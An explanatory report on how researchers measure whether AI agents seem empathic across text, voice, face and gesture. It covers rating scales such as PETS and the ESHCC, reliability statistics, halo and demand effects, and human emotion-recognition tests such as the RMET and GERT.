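# Testing whether an AI agent's emotional expression is perceived as empathic in text, voice, face and gesture

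## What a test of an agent's empathy measures

Tests of empathy in artificial agents measure how well people think an agent understands someone's feelings and responds to them. Researchers call this judgement perceived empathy. The agent may be a chatbot, a voice assistant, a robot or a virtual human (an animated character that converses with a user). Psychologists have proposed ways of measuring empathy in people since the 1940s, and computer scientists have borrowed many of them, but no standard method exists for machines. In *Measuring perceived empathy in dialogue systems*, Concannon and Tomalin (2023) found that research teams used such different measures that it was usually impossible to tell which of two systems conveyed more empathy.

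Suppose a user who has just lost a job tells an agent in a shaking voice, "I'm fine, it's only a job." The agent could be a chatbot that receives a transcript and types a reply, a voice assistant that answers aloud, or a virtual human with a voice, a face and hands. A tester can ask separately whether the agent recognised the user's emotion, whether people can identify the emotion the agent displays in return, and whether its response seems empathic.

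### Why the answers come apart

A virtual human might correctly recognize distress in the user's shaking voice but then display a sad face that viewers take for boredom. Or its sadness might be unmistakable, but the user still finds the response hollow because they wanted advice on telling their family. *SENSE-7* (2025), a study of users' own judgements during sustained conversations with an AI system, found that emotionally expressive replies could make the agent seem superficial or insincere when they missed what the user wanted.

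An agent can also seem empathic without recognising a person's emotion. In *Evaluating Levels of Emotional Contagion with an Embodied Conversational Agent*, Yalçın and DiPaola (2019) recorded a virtual human on a video call, listening to an actor tell a happy, sad or angry story. One version only nodded when the speaker paused. Another nodded and copied the speaker's facial movements without classifying the emotion. A third nodded, classified the speaker's emotion and displayed its own expression of that emotion. Thirty-six people watched all three and rated the agent's empathy on a scale from −32 to +32. The agent that only nodded averaged −5.5, the copying agent 5.2 and the classifying agent 8.2. The difference between the last two could be due to chance.

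Copying the speaker's expression worked less well when the stories became complicated. With simple stories, there had been no clear difference between the copying agent and the classifying agent. In a later experiment, the actor moved through excitement, disgust, worry and happiness while talking about a new dog, and the agent spoke at the end. The copying agent kept the speaker's expression and said something generic, such as "I understand", while the classifying agent chose a remark and an expression to fit the emotion of the whole story. The copying agent scored 0.8 and the classifying agent 7.2, and viewers described the copying agent as "confused" and "indifferent". The agents differed in both words and face, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Copying may also fail when a user forces a smile while saying "I'm fine", because the agent would smile back.

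### Understanding a feeling and sharing it

Psychologists commonly distinguish cognitive from affective empathy. Cognitive empathy is understanding what another person feels, without necessarily feeling it too. Affective empathy is an emotional response to the other person's state, such as feeling sad because they are sad. A reply like "You say it's only a job, but it sounds as though it mattered to you" conveys mostly understanding, while "Oh no, I'm so sorry" conveys mostly feeling.

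People respond differently to affective and cognitive empathy. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) varied them separately, each at a minimal, medium or maximal level. More affective empathy made the language model seem warmer, while more cognitive empathy made it seem more competent, though nearly all of the gain in competence came between the minimal and medium levels (0.74 of the 0.80 points). However, people did not fully separate the two kinds. When the model showed minimal affective empathy, a medium level of cognitive empathy also raised ratings of its affective empathy. If a test asks only "How empathic was it?", it is therefore unclear which kind a rater has in mind.

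None of these ratings requires the agent to have any empathy. Concannon and Tomalin distinguish perceived empathy from inherent empathy, the capacity someone actually has, which researchers can estimate only indirectly even in humans. They cite a study in which offenders with stronger psychopathic traits described themselves as just as empathic as the comparison group did. Self-reports from agents are no better. When Concannon and Tomalin asked the chatbot BlenderBot3 whether it was empathetic, it answered that of course it was. *Toward Artificial Empathy for Human-Centered Design* (2023) makes the same objection to giving an AI system a standard self-report questionnaire, because the system can easily produce high-empathy answers that would not amount to understanding. Researchers therefore rely on how the agent comes across to somebody else.

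### Who feels for whom

The literature on "empathic agents" covers both agents that respond to a person's emotion and agents that a person feels empathy for. Paiva, Leite and colleagues (2017), in *Empathy in Virtual Agents and Robots*, describe the first as observers and the second as targets of empathy. Aylett (2016), in *Am I bovvered?*, traces the distinction to a 2004 paper on characters that show empathy and characters that trigger it in users.

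FearNot!, a program about school bullying, belongs to the second group. A child watches one cartoon character bully another and then advises the victim on what to do. The designers wanted the child to feel sorry for the victim, so they made the characters resemble their audience, even dressing them in uniforms for British schools. In a trial with 1,129 children, those identified beforehand as victims of bullying were more likely to escape it than victims in a control group, but the effect was significant only in the UK and only at the first follow-up. This result does not show whether the character seemed to understand the child.

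Both directions of empathy can occur in one conversation. If the virtual human looks crushed by the news about the job, the user may feel sorry for it and still think it a poor listener. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) reviews studies which found that people feel empathy toward mistreated robots and customer-service chatbots, and that humanlike design strengthens the feeling. A more humanlike face could therefore raise empathy *toward* the agent without making the agent seem more empathic, and a loosely worded question would measure the user's empathy instead of the agent's perceived empathy.

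### Who rates, and against what

A first-person rating comes from the person who talked with the agent. A third-person rating comes from an observer who reads, hears or watches the exchange. (Concannon and Tomalin count from the agent's side, so they call the user's rating second-person.)

Users know whether they wanted comfort or a change of subject, which an observer has to guess. They also remember the rest of the conversation. Participants in *SENSE-7* criticised the agent for neglecting personal history they had already shared and making them repeat it, a fault that an observer with a short clip would never notice. But each conversation has only one user, and current systems seldom give the same reply twice, so nobody else can repeat the exchange to check the rating. Concannon and Tomalin therefore favour observers, because several of them can rate the same transcript. This is a good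 argument when the aim is to rank two systems, but a weaker one when the aim is to find out whether the user felt understood.

A score also needs to be compared with the score of a second version of the agent or of a human. In a within-subjects design, such as the nodding and copying experiment, every participant rates every version, so a person's tendency to rate generously cancels out. The drawback is that participants can compare the versions and may guess what the experimenter is testing. The order of the versions also affects the ratings, so Yalçın and DiPaola varied it from person to person.

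In a between-subjects design, each participant meets only one version of the agent. *Evaluating Affective Feedback of the 3D Agent Max* (Becker, Prendinger and colleagues, 2005) used this design with 32 people, who played a competitive card game against a virtual human called Max. They were split into four groups of eight. The first group met a Max without emotions, and the second a Max that reacted only to its own play. In the third group, Max also showed distress at the player's good moves. The fourth group met a "positively empathic" Max, which looked happy when the player did well and sorry when the player seemed upset. The positively empathic Max got higher ratings for caring than the Max that showed distress at good moves, but the difference fell just short of the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). With only eight people per group, one or two unusually generous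 raters can shift the average a lot.

### Reliability and construct validity

Reliability is the extent to which a measurement comes out much the same when different people make it or the same people repeat it. Construct validity is the extent to which a score reflects the quality it is named after.

Suppose ten people listen to the voice assistant's reply to the shaking voice and rate its empathy from 1 to 7. Nearly all of them give it a 6, and do so again a week later, so the rating is reliable. Now suppose the assistant answers the same user in the same pleasant voice with "Great, glad that's sorted," and the ten listeners still give it a 6. They still agree with one another, but they have been rating the voice rather than the empathy of the reply. If the rating were unreliable, the scores would be scattered from 1 to 7, and each would depend more on the listener than on the reply. Some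 scatter is legitimate because people differ in what they find empathic.

The developers of XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot they describe as empathetic, used a measure with this fault. They assessed the chatbot's empathy by counting active users and turns per conversation. A computer can count turns without error, but Concannon and Tomalin object that a person may play a computer game all day without finding it empathetic, and that a chatbot can lengthen a conversation just by asking more questions.

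The same doubt applies to human ratings. *Evaluating Empathy in Artificial Agents* (Yalçın, 2019) lists looks, humanlikeness and fluency of movement among the things that may change an empathy rating without being part of empathy. Empathic reactions can also change how people rate an agent's looks. Players in the card game judged Max's appearance more attractive when Max reacted empathically, though the 3D figure was the same throughout.

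The card game also shows that results depend on which quality is tested. Becker and colleagues measured the players' skin conductance, which rises with stress, and found it highest with the positively empathic Max, the version that players had rated most caring. Their analysis used 87 moments of play from 32 people, so it counted some players more than once, and the evidence is weaker than its p-values imply. They suggest that an opponent who is delighted by your good moves seems unnatural. An agent can seem caring and still be unsettling, so a test of perceived empathy doesn't measure how comfortable people are with the agent.

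### From Kismet to language models

Kismet, a robot head that Cynthia Breazeal developed at MIT in the late 1990s, could not hold a conversation in words. *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots* (Breazeal, 2003) describes how it detected a speaker's intent from tone of voice and responded with babble, posture and facial expressions, using movable eyelids, eyebrows, lips and ears. Breazeal first tested whether people could read its face in isolation, and then how the whole robot engaged people face to face. If someone had said "I'm fine, it's only a job" in a shaking voice, Kismet could have responded to the shake but not to the words, whereas a chatbot that receives a transcript has only the words.

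Max, an agent built at the University of Bielefeld, grunted and moaned but did not speak in the card game, and it inferred the player's emotions partly from sensors on the fingers and cheek. *Simulating Empathy for the Virtual Human Max* (Boukricha, Becker and Wachsmuth) describes an empathy process with a cognitive component, which reasons about beliefs, desires and intentions, and an affective component based on Max's simulated emotions. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026) describes the SEMAINE project's Sensitive Artificial Listener (SAL) as one of the first systems to process a user's video and speech in real time and give both facial and verbal feedback. Users preferred it to versions with expressionless voices and faces. By 2013 a virtual counsellor could adapt its words and expressions to a person trying to change a health habit, and participants strongly preferred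 it to a neutral version and to plain text.

The designers of these agents mostly worked from psychological theory and built the emotional logic themselves. Large language models instead learn to produce empathic dialogue from large amounts of text. Their replies fit the context far better, but Lim and Yalçin note that designers have less control over them and less theory to explain them, and that synchronising speech, face and body in real time is still difficult. Speech language models process the sound of the voice as well as the words, so the model that composes the answer can detect a shake in the user's voice. A virtual human can now combine such a model with an animated face and body, so a tester has many more parts to check when a response goes wrong.

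### Yalçın's proposal to test by levels

Yalçın proposed evaluating both the agent as a whole and its individual capabilities. In a system-level evaluation, people interact with the complete agent and judge it, or observers judge a recording. A feature-level evaluation tests one capability at a time.

Yalçın arranged the capabilities in three levels, following evolutionary accounts in which complex forms of empathy grow out of simpler ones. The foundation is emotional communication, which means recognising and expressing emotions; a tester should check both in every channel the agent uses. The next level is emotion regulation, which adjusts a response to factors such as mood and personality so that the agent doesn't simply mirror whatever it detects. The top level consists of cognitive processes, which are appraisal (working out what an event means for the person it happens to) and taking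 that person's perspective.

Testing the parts separately helps locate errors that carry through to the agent's response. If the virtual human answers the user's shaking voice with a bright "Good to hear!" and raters mark it down, the low score doesn't show what went wrong. The agent may have missed the tremor, detected it but given more weight to the words, or recognized that the user was upset but failed to work out why losing a job would matter. Each fault needs a different fix, and a test of emotion recognition would reveal only the first.

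An agent could do well on every part and still get a poor overall rating, and the agent that copied faces was rated fairly well without recognizing emotions. Some levels also have better tests than others. Yalçın found well-established measures for emotion recognition. Measures of regulation existed, but researchers in this field had not adopted them, and there was no standard test of an agent's cognitive processes. To assess the whole system, some researchers had reworded questionnaires on which people describe their own empathy so that a user or an observer could describe the agent's. Yalçın noted that nobody had validated the reworded versions.

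## Questionnaires for rating how empathic an agent seems

A rating scale replaces the question "How empathic was it?" with several narrower statements and averages people's ratings of them. A single question is quicker to answer, but if a rater takes "empathic" to mean "polite", the whole score is wrong. Misreading one of ten differently worded statements affects the average less. Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues (2024) wrote new statements for the *Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS)* instead of rewording a questionnaire about human empathy. PETS has since had far more testing than competing scales.

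### From a hundred statements to ten

Researchers developing a questionnaire start with many more statements than they need. Schmidmaier and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists in psychology and human-computer interaction and used the interviews to write 100 statements about an empathic system. Eight other experts rated how relevant each statement was, and the team dropped the 55 that fewer than five experts considered relevant. This cutoff was more lenient than the usual recommendation of seven out of eight. A focus group then reworded the remaining statements and cut them to 38.

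Next, 324 people each read or listened to one of 18 short scenarios and imagined being the user. In one, a robot in a doctor's waiting room comforts an anxious patient; in its counterpart, a digital kiosk collects the patient's details. Participants rated all 38 statements on sliders from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 100 ("strongly agree").

The team then ran a factor analysis, which finds groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together. If people who think the system understood their goals also tend to think it understood their needs, the two statements probably reflect one underlying judgement, called a factor. A statement's loading is the strength of its link to a factor. The team found two factors and kept the 12 statements with loadings of at least 0.75.

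That first analysis was exploratory, so it derived the groups from the ratings. The team then ran a confirmatory factor analysis, which fixes the groups in advance and tests whether they fit new people's answers. Two hundred participants each watched one of four new animated videos and rated the 12 statements. The fit was slightly poor, so the team removed two more statements, and the ten-item version fitted well in a further sample of 100.

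Six of the ten items form a factor called Emotional Responsiveness (ER). They cover whether the system considered the user's mental state, seemed emotionally intelligent, expressed emotions, sympathised, showed interest and helped the user cope. The other four form Understanding and Trust (UT): whether the system understood the user's goals, needs and intentions, and whether the user trusted it. The total is a weighted average of the two factor scores:

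PETS = 0.6 × ER + 0.4 × UT

The ER and UT scores are weighted by their number of items, so the total equals the plain average of all ten sliders. If a user averages 50 on the ER items and 80 on the UT items, the agent scores 62.

Choosing items by their factor loadings can remove relevant items and keep less relevant ones. The team dropped "The system understood my perspective", which is close to the textbook definition of cognitive empathy, because it loaded about equally on both factors (0.43 and 0.46). They kept "I trusted the system" because it loaded cleanly on one factor, although people can trust a system without finding it empathic. Anyone who uses PETS to study whether empathic agents earn more trust is therefore partly correlating trust with itself.

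The published reference scores for the four videos also seem to contain an error. The UT averages match the totals only if the sum of the four items is divided by six instead of four. Dividing by four raises the empathic robot's UT score from 49.7 to about 75, and that of a purely functional game-training app from 37.3 to about 56. The same app scored only 17.7 on ER, so an app can evidently get a middling score for "understanding" just by doing what its user wants.

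### Cronbach's alpha

When 51 participants repeated the ratings twelve weeks later, their total scores correlated at 0.89 with the first set, though the UT scores managed only 0.67. Most papers report a different reliability figure, Cronbach's alpha, which researchers can calculate from a single sitting. It measures how closely the items go together:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores)

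Here *k* is the number of items, and variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If the items rise and fall together, the variance of the totals is much larger than the sum of the item variances, so the fraction shrinks and alpha approaches 1. If the items are unrelated, the two are equal and alpha is 0.

Suppose four people rate the voice assistant's reply to "I'm fine, it's only a job" on three items, from 1 to 7:

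| Rater | Understood my needs | Understood my goals | Showed interest in me | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 | 6 | 19 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 32.5 |

The item variances add up to 11.5, so α = 3/2 × (1 − 11.5/32.5) = 0.97, which most researchers would call excellent.

If we relabelled the columns "pleasant voice", "attractive design" and "easy to use" but kept the numbers, alpha would still be 0.97, because the formula uses only the ratings. A high alpha shows that the items measure something in common, which could be how much people liked the voice. Alpha also doesn't measure agreement between raters, whether human or AI, which needs a separate statistic. Raters A and D disagree completely about the reply, and their disagreement is part of why alpha is so high.

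Alpha also rises with the number of items on a scale. If items correlate at 0.3 on average, alpha is about 0.56 for three items and 0.81 for ten.

PETS has an alpha of 0.96 for the full scale, 0.96 for ER and 0.87 for UT. The full-scale alpha is high even though the factor analysis found two factors, so a high alpha doesn't show that a scale measures a single thing. The study design also raised alpha, because each participant rated one of four very different videos. The published means and standard deviations imply that about 60 per cent of the variation in total scores came from which video a person saw. If everyone had rated the same agent, with the same measurement error, alpha would have been roughly 0.90. A tester comparing two similar chatbots should expect this lower figure, which is still high.

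### Scales for observers, patients and customers

PETS is meant for the person who used the system. The Empathy Scale for Human-Computer Communication (ESHCC), which Concannon and Tomalin proposed, is for an observer who reads the whole conversation and rates ten qualities from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extensively"). Nine of these qualities, including warmth, responsiveness and acceptance of the other person's feelings, come from the Therapist Empathy Scale, which observers use to rate therapy sessions. Concannon and Tomalin said that the ESHCC still needed a rigorous validation study.

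The tenth quality, fallacy avoidance, is new. An agent loses marks for implausible claims about its own life, such as recommending camomile tea because "it often helps me when I can't sleep". By contrast, a system scores higher on one PETS item if it "expressed emotions".

A chatbot experiment shows how PETS and the ESHCC could give different results. Schmidmaier, Rupp and Mayer (2025), in *Using a Secondary Channel to Display the Internal Empathic Resonance*, had 188 people chat about a difficult situation with someone in their lives. The model produced a reply and a short "inner thought" in both groups, but only one group saw the thought, such as "That makes me sad". Displaying it raised PETS scores by 14.7 per cent. Part of the increase may follow from what PETS asks, since a thought that states a feeling is direct evidence for the item on expressing emotions. An observer using the ESHCC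 could mark the same thought down for claiming a feeling the chatbot can't have.

Therapy and medicine have older scales that the client or patient fills in. In the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, from 1962, therapy clients rate statements about how well the therapist understands and accepts them. Putta and colleagues' questionnaire for artificial agents includes a similar statement, that the agent "appreciates exactly how the things I experience feel to me". This statement is a demanding test of understanding, but users who believe that no machine can appreciate anything may give it the lowest rating however good the agent's reply was.

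Patients use the CARE measure (Consultation and Relational Empathy) to rate a doctor after an appointment. One item is about whether the doctor was really listening and "not looking at the notes or the computer". Concannon and Tomalin point out that this item makes no sense for a chatbot, though it would make sense for a virtual human that can look away. CARE's answers run from "poor" to "excellent", so it resembles a satisfaction survey.

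Customer-service research uses "empathy" even more loosely. SERVQUAL, a standard service-quality questionnaire from the 1980s, has five items under that heading, including whether a firm gives customers individual attention and whether its opening hours suit them. A chatbot available at all hours would score well on the opening-hours item even if it never recognized that a customer was upset.

*Empatía Percibida en Interacciones Humano-Agente* (Hitos-García, Gutiérrez-Vela and colleagues, 2026) compares the instruments available for artificial agents. One is the RoPE (Robot's Perceived Empathy) scale, which has 18 items on empathic understanding and empathic response, plus four extra items. Its developers had published only a preliminary check by experts. A later study found that RoPE scores changed when a medical chatbot's replies did, which is encouraging, but the scores may also reflect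 things other than empathy. Hitos-García and colleagues also propose a new questionnaire for older adults, who may find long ones tiring.

### What the wordings pick up

Most of these scales contain at least one item that a person could rate highly for a reason other than perceived empathy. The statements that the PETS team discarded help identify such items, because many resemble items in other questionnaires.

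| Wording | Source | What a high rating may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| "The system understood my needs" | PETS | Perceived empathy, or a useful tool |
| "I cared for the system" | Discarded from PETS | Empathy toward the agent |
| "I felt an emotional connection with the system" | Discarded from PETS | Closeness |
| "The system provided a good user experience" | Discarded from PETS | General quality |
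| Appearance or audio is "pleasant, good, and inviting" | Putta and colleagues | Liking its looks or sound |
| Opening hours suit the customer | SERVQUAL | Convenience |

Changing the subject of a questionnaire item often changes whose empathy it measures. "The system cared about me" concerns perceived empathy, while "I cared for the system" concerns the user's own feelings. In *Talk, Listen, Connect* (2024), crowd workers judged emotional narratives by how much empathy they themselves felt. This is a reasonable way to learn what moves readers, but it measures the readers' empathy.

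A whole questionnaire can also leave the direction of empathy unclear. Hitos-García and colleagues include in their comparison the QEAE, a 16-item questionnaire developed to understand the empathic relationships people form with robots. Its four dimensions include "self-empathy" and "reciprocal empathy", so a total score would mix what the user feels with what the robot seems to feel.

Closeness is harder to separate from empathy, because feeling understood often makes people feel close. But a user can feel close to an agent out of habit or because it is always available, and can feel understood by a stranger on a helpline. One study of a virtual counsellor nonetheless counted closeness as affective empathy.

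### Halo effects

Even a well-worded item can measure something other than perceived empathy because of the halo effect, the tendency to let one strong impression affect ratings of unrelated qualities. For example, players of the card game found Max better-looking because he reacted empathically. The reverse can also happen, with a pleasant voice making the words seem more understanding.

A strong halo would make separate factors hard to tell apart, and the two PETS factors were hard to tell apart when the scale was translated into Chinese. Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale*, had 200 people in mainland China rate dubbed versions of the four videos and compared their ratings with those of 200 people who had used the English scale. The two factors correlated at 0.85 in English and 0.94 in Chinese.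 Two factors fitted the Chinese ratings only slightly better than one, and the researchers suggest reading the two scores as aspects of "a common impression". The high correlations don't prove a halo, since an agent that responds well to emotions may really seem to understand more, but they do mean that a difference between the two scores carries little information.

A discriminant check tests whether a scale measures something different from related scales. The same people fill in a second questionnaire about a quality that should be distinct, and if the two sets of scores correlate almost perfectly, the new scale adds almost nothing. Schmidmaier and colleagues ran this check on PETS with 96 participants. The two PETS factors correlated at only 0.10 and 0.13 with ease of use, and at 0.16 and 0.30 with trust in the system's performance.

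The results for humanlikeness were less clear. In one analysis, its correlations with the PETS factors were about 0.35 and 0.33. In another, the confidence intervals reached as high as 0.86, which the researchers called a marginal problem. They also did not measure how much people liked the system, although liking is the most likely source of a halo effect.

The team also checked whether PETS scores differed between empathic and non-empathic systems, and the difference was very large (about two standard deviations). But the empathic robot talked, gestured and blushed, while the non-empathic system was a touchscreen app, so a questionnaire about friendliness or liveliness would probably have separated them just as well.

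A better test would change one thing at a time. The voice assistant could say "It sounds as though it mattered to you" in a pleasant voice to half the listeners and in a flat voice to the rest. The words show the same understanding in both cases, so higher ratings of "understood my needs" for the pleasant voice would suggest a halo effect. A second comparison could keep the voice the same and change the words to "Great, glad that's sorted." If the scale measures perceived empathy, ratings should differ much more when the words change than when the voice does.

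### Demand effects

Participants also try to work out what a study is about, and some give the answers they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call demand effects. Empathy studies are prone to these effects because participants can easily guess the hypothesis when they see a chatbot say "I understand how you feel" and then have to rate how understanding it was on ten sliders.

*Using Nonverbal Cues in Empathic Multi-Modal LLM-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that shows how much people's beliefs about a chatbot can affect their ratings of it. Two hundred people typed to a chatbot about upsetting encounters. One group used it without a camera. A placebo group turned on their webcams and was told that the chatbot could react to their facial expressions, but the chatbot received no information about their faces.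 In two other groups, the chatbot did receive descriptions of users' expressions.

Participants rated whether the system had clearly recognised their facial expressions. The median rating was 5.5 out of 100 in the group without a camera and 53.8 in the placebo group, close to the 61.0 and 69.2 in the groups whose faces the system did read. Most of the rating therefore came from the instructions. Some of the placebo group may have been trying to please the researchers, and others may have sincerely believed what they had been told.

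PETS scores differed little between groups. The medians were 79.2 without a camera, 78.6 in the placebo group and about 82 in the other two, and the differences could easily be due to chance. This kind of suggestion may not affect PETS scores, perhaps because none of the items mentions faces. Or the scores may already have been too high to rise much. Repeating the test with a chatbot that scores lower would help to distinguish these explanations.

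Behaviour offers a partial check on questionnaire ratings, because participants usually don't know which of their actions the researcher is counting. In this experiment, 102 of the 200 people explicitly thanked the chatbot, some warmly. Thanks are weak evidence of perceived empathy, though, because people also thank cash machines, and the experts who screened the PETS statements had rejected "I thanked the system" as irrelevant to empathy. Testers could instead count how often users repeat themselves or correct the agent, which bears more directly on whether they felt understood. These counts work best alongside a questionnaire. If an agent's ratings go up while its users correct it just as often, a halo or demand effect becomes a more plausible explanation for the rise.

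### Whether an item means the same in another channel

A chatbot's PETS score can be compared with a virtual human's only if the items work the same way for both, a property called measurement invariance. Researchers test it in stages. Configural invariance means that the items group into the same factors for both agents. Metric invariance also requires each item to have the same loading for both. Scalar invariance further requires that people with the same overall opinion of an agent give the same rating on each item, whichever agent they rated. Average scores can be safely compared only if scalar invariance holds.

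PETS has passed all three tests in comparisons of its German and Chinese translations with the English version. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (Schmidmaier, Schöberl and colleagues, 2025) reported the German results, and the 2026 translation study reported the Chinese ones. Both studies compared their new ratings with the same 200 English-language responses. However, the trust item had a weaker link to its factor in German than in English, and a stronger one in Chinese.

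The questionnaire passed the tests for invariance, which is necessary for a fair comparison between groups but doesn't guarantee one. Chinese and English-language participants rated the two empathic systems about equally, but the Chinese participants rated the two non-empathic apps much higher, by as much as 52 points on ER. Schmidmaier and colleagues suggest that cultures may read an absence of empathy differently. They also note that different companies recruited the two groups, and that Chinese respondents may be less inclined to use the bottom of a scale. A reluctance to give low ratings would raise scores on all ten items together, and an invariance test would not distinguish that from a higher opinion of the app.

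No published validation of PETS has made the same comparison between channels. Its developers varied the channels in their scenarios and removed wording that assumed speech, changing "what I was saying" to "what I was communicating". The items can therefore be used for text, voice and robots, but this doesn't show that they work equally well for each. For example, people may find it much easier to agree that "The system expressed emotions" when a robot blushes than when a chatbot types calm sentences. The robot would then score higher on that item even among people who found the two equally empathic.

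The existing videos can't separate the effect of channel from that of situation, because the robot supported someone playing a board game while the voice assistant helped at an office. Situation affects scores even within text. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), chatbots scored 45 on ER when the conversation was about feelings and 37 when it was about habits. Its chatbot with no visible "thinking" averaged 46 on the full scale, far below the 79 for the text-only chatbot in the webcam experiment.

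The rival scales, RoPE and the ESHCC, have not been fully validated even within one channel. The ESHCC's items were adapted from a therapist scale to suit text. Observers using the therapist scale listen for a voice with "a soft resonance", while those using the ESHCC look for vocabulary and sentence structure that match the user's feelings. Observers using the ESHCC to rate a voice assistant would work from a transcript, so they couldn't give it credit for a gentle tone of voice.

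A proper test would give three separate groups of people the same replies to the same kinds of problem, one group in text, one in speech and one through a virtual human. Each group would need a few hundred participants, about as many as the translations used per language.

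## How human emotion-reading tests are built and how sound they are

To test an agent's emotion recognition on its own, researchers often use tests that psychologists designed to score how well people identify emotions from a standard set of faces, voices, clips or written situations. Test-takers usually pick one label from a fixed list, a format known as forced choice, and get a point for each right answer. Someone has to decide which answers are right, and the questions may not all measure the same ability, even though a score of 30 out of 36 looks more objective than an empathy rating of 6 out of 7.

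### The main batteries

The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test (RMET) is the best-known emotion-reading test. Test-takers see 36 black-and-white photographs of the area around a person's eyes and choose which of four words best describes what each person is thinking or feeling. The designers wanted a test that adults would find difficult, and whole faces showing happiness or anger are too easy, so they showed only the eyes and used subtler states, such as "pensive" and "distrustful". Higgins, Savalei and colleagues (2025), in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties*, analysed scores from nine groups, whose averages ranged from about 24 to 28 out of 36.

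All the eyes in the RMET belong to white people, and words such as "flirtatious" are paired only with women's eyes. Kim, Kaduthodil and colleagues (2024), in *Multiracial Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test (MRMET)*, made a 37-item alternative with professional actors of different ages and races. They also left out words above a fifth-grade reading level, such as "baffled". Half of the new test correlated with half of the old one at about 0.40, nearly as strongly as the two halves of each test correlated with each other (0.43 and 0.45). This makes the two tests almost interchangeable, but Kim and colleagues had chosen items partly because they correlated with the RMET, so any doubt about what the RMET measures probably applies to the new test too. People of European descent still scored higher on the new test, by 7.1 percentage points on European faces and 4.1 on other faces.

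The Geneva Emotion Recognition Test (GERT) includes the voice and more of the body than eye photographs show. In each of its 83 video clips, which last one to four seconds, one of ten actors speaks a meaningless sentence with emotion. Test-takers choose from 14 emotions, six of them positive. In many older tests, happiness is the only positive option, so a smile gives the answer away. *Introducing the Geneva Emotion Recognition Test*, by Schlegel, Grandjean and Scherer, reports that 295 German speakers got 67 per cent right on average. They recognised relief 86 per cent of the time but surprise only 42 per cent. Many researchers use a 42-clip version, the GERT-S.

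The Profile of Nonverbal Sensitivity (PONS), from 1979, separates face, body and voice. Its short form, the MiniPONS, has 64 two-second recordings of one young woman acting out 20 situations. Sixteen show only her face, 16 show only her body, 16 contain only her voice, and 16 combine face and voice. The designers masked her words by filtering the sound or by cutting and shuffling it, which keeps the tone but removes the meaning. Test-takers choose between two descriptions of each recording. For one silent clip of her face, the University of Geneva's *MiniPONS User Manual* lists the options "threatening someone" and "expressing jealous anger". The control group in *The Impact of Poor Nonverbal Social Perception on Functional Capacity in Schizophrenia* averaged 11.2 out of 16 for the body, 11.8 each for the face and the voice, and 12.8 for face and voice combined.

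The Diagnostic Analysis of Nonverbal Accuracy (DANVA) also tests faces and voices separately. The second edition has sets of 24 photographs and 24 recordings, and test-takers label each one happy, sad, angry or fearful. Every recording contains the same neutral sentence about leaving the room and coming back later. Researchers often report the number of errors, or a score relative to people of the same age. Schlegel and colleagues consider tests with so few emotions fairly easy. In *Shared Environment Effects on Children's Emotion Recognition*, the face and voice scores of 344 seven-year-olds correlated at only 0.30, so a score in one channel is a poor guide to the score in the other.

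Other tests cover understanding emotions as well as recognizing them. The Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) includes pictures of faces and questions about what causes emotions and how to manage them. The current edition, *MSCEIT 2*, gives separate scores for perceiving, connecting, understanding and managing emotions. Its publisher, MHS, supplies norms from 3,000 people in the United States and Canada for comparison with a person's results.

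The Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU) is entirely verbal. In one item, Eve's irritating neighbour moves to another state, and the test-taker chooses whether Eve is most likely to feel regret, hope, relief, sadness or joy. Hendel and Brysbaert (2026), in *On the Construct Validity of Performance-Based Emotion Recognition Tests*, gave the 25 best STEU items to 227 adults, who averaged 70 per cent. The companion Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM) also uses written situations, but test-takers choose the most effective way to deal with the emotions involved, so it tests judgement about what to do more than emotion recognition.

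Percentages from different batteries are not comparable, partly because guessing earns more points on some than on others:

| Test | Material | Options per item | Expected score from guessing | Average human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMET | 36 photographs of eyes | 4 | 25% | 68–77% |
| Multiracial RMET | 37 photographs of eyes | 4 | 25% | 63–69% |
| GERT | 83 clips with sound | 14 | 7% | 67% |
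| MiniPONS | 64 clips of face, body or voice | 2 | 50% | 74% |
| STEU (short form) | 25 written situations | 5 | 20% | 70% |

None of these batteries tests how people interpret words and voice that conflict, as when a user says "I'm fine, it's only a job" in a shaking voice. By design, the GERT, PONS and DANVA have either no meaningful words or only neutral ones, so that people have to rely on the expression. The STEU has words but no voice. A test-taker could therefore do well on all of them and still not know whether to believe the words or the voice when they conflict.

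### Who decides the right answer

Designers can take the right answer from the emotion that the actor meant to show, from the judgement of experts, or from the majority opinion of ordinary viewers. Suppose a test includes a silent clip of an actor whose director has told them to look relieved about leaving a job they hated. The actor breathes out, lowers their head and looks at the floor. A hundred viewers and ten emotion researchers then choose a label:

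| Label | Viewers (of 100) | Experts (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Sad | 55 | 3 |
| Ashamed | 20 | 6 |
| Relieved | 15 | 1 |
| Bored | 10 | 0 |

The right answer is "relieved" if the test's designers go by the actor's intention, "ashamed" if they go by the experts, and "sad" if they go by the majority. A viewer who noticed the breath and chose "relieved" gets a point only under the first method.

Each method has a drawback. An actor may perform an emotion badly, and even a good performance may not resemble the way people look when they feel it. Experts may rely on a wrong theory. Majority opinion shows how an expression strikes most people, but someone who reads faces better than most will sometimes lose points for disagreeing with them.

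The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test (RMET) uses majority opinion to decide which answers are correct. Its photographs came from magazines, so nobody knows what the people in them were feeling. The designers chose a target word and three alternatives for each photograph, then tested 40 items on 225 people. They kept an item if at least half of the group chose the target and no more than a quarter chose any one alternative. Thirty-six items met these criteria. The invented clip would also meet them, with "sad" as its target.

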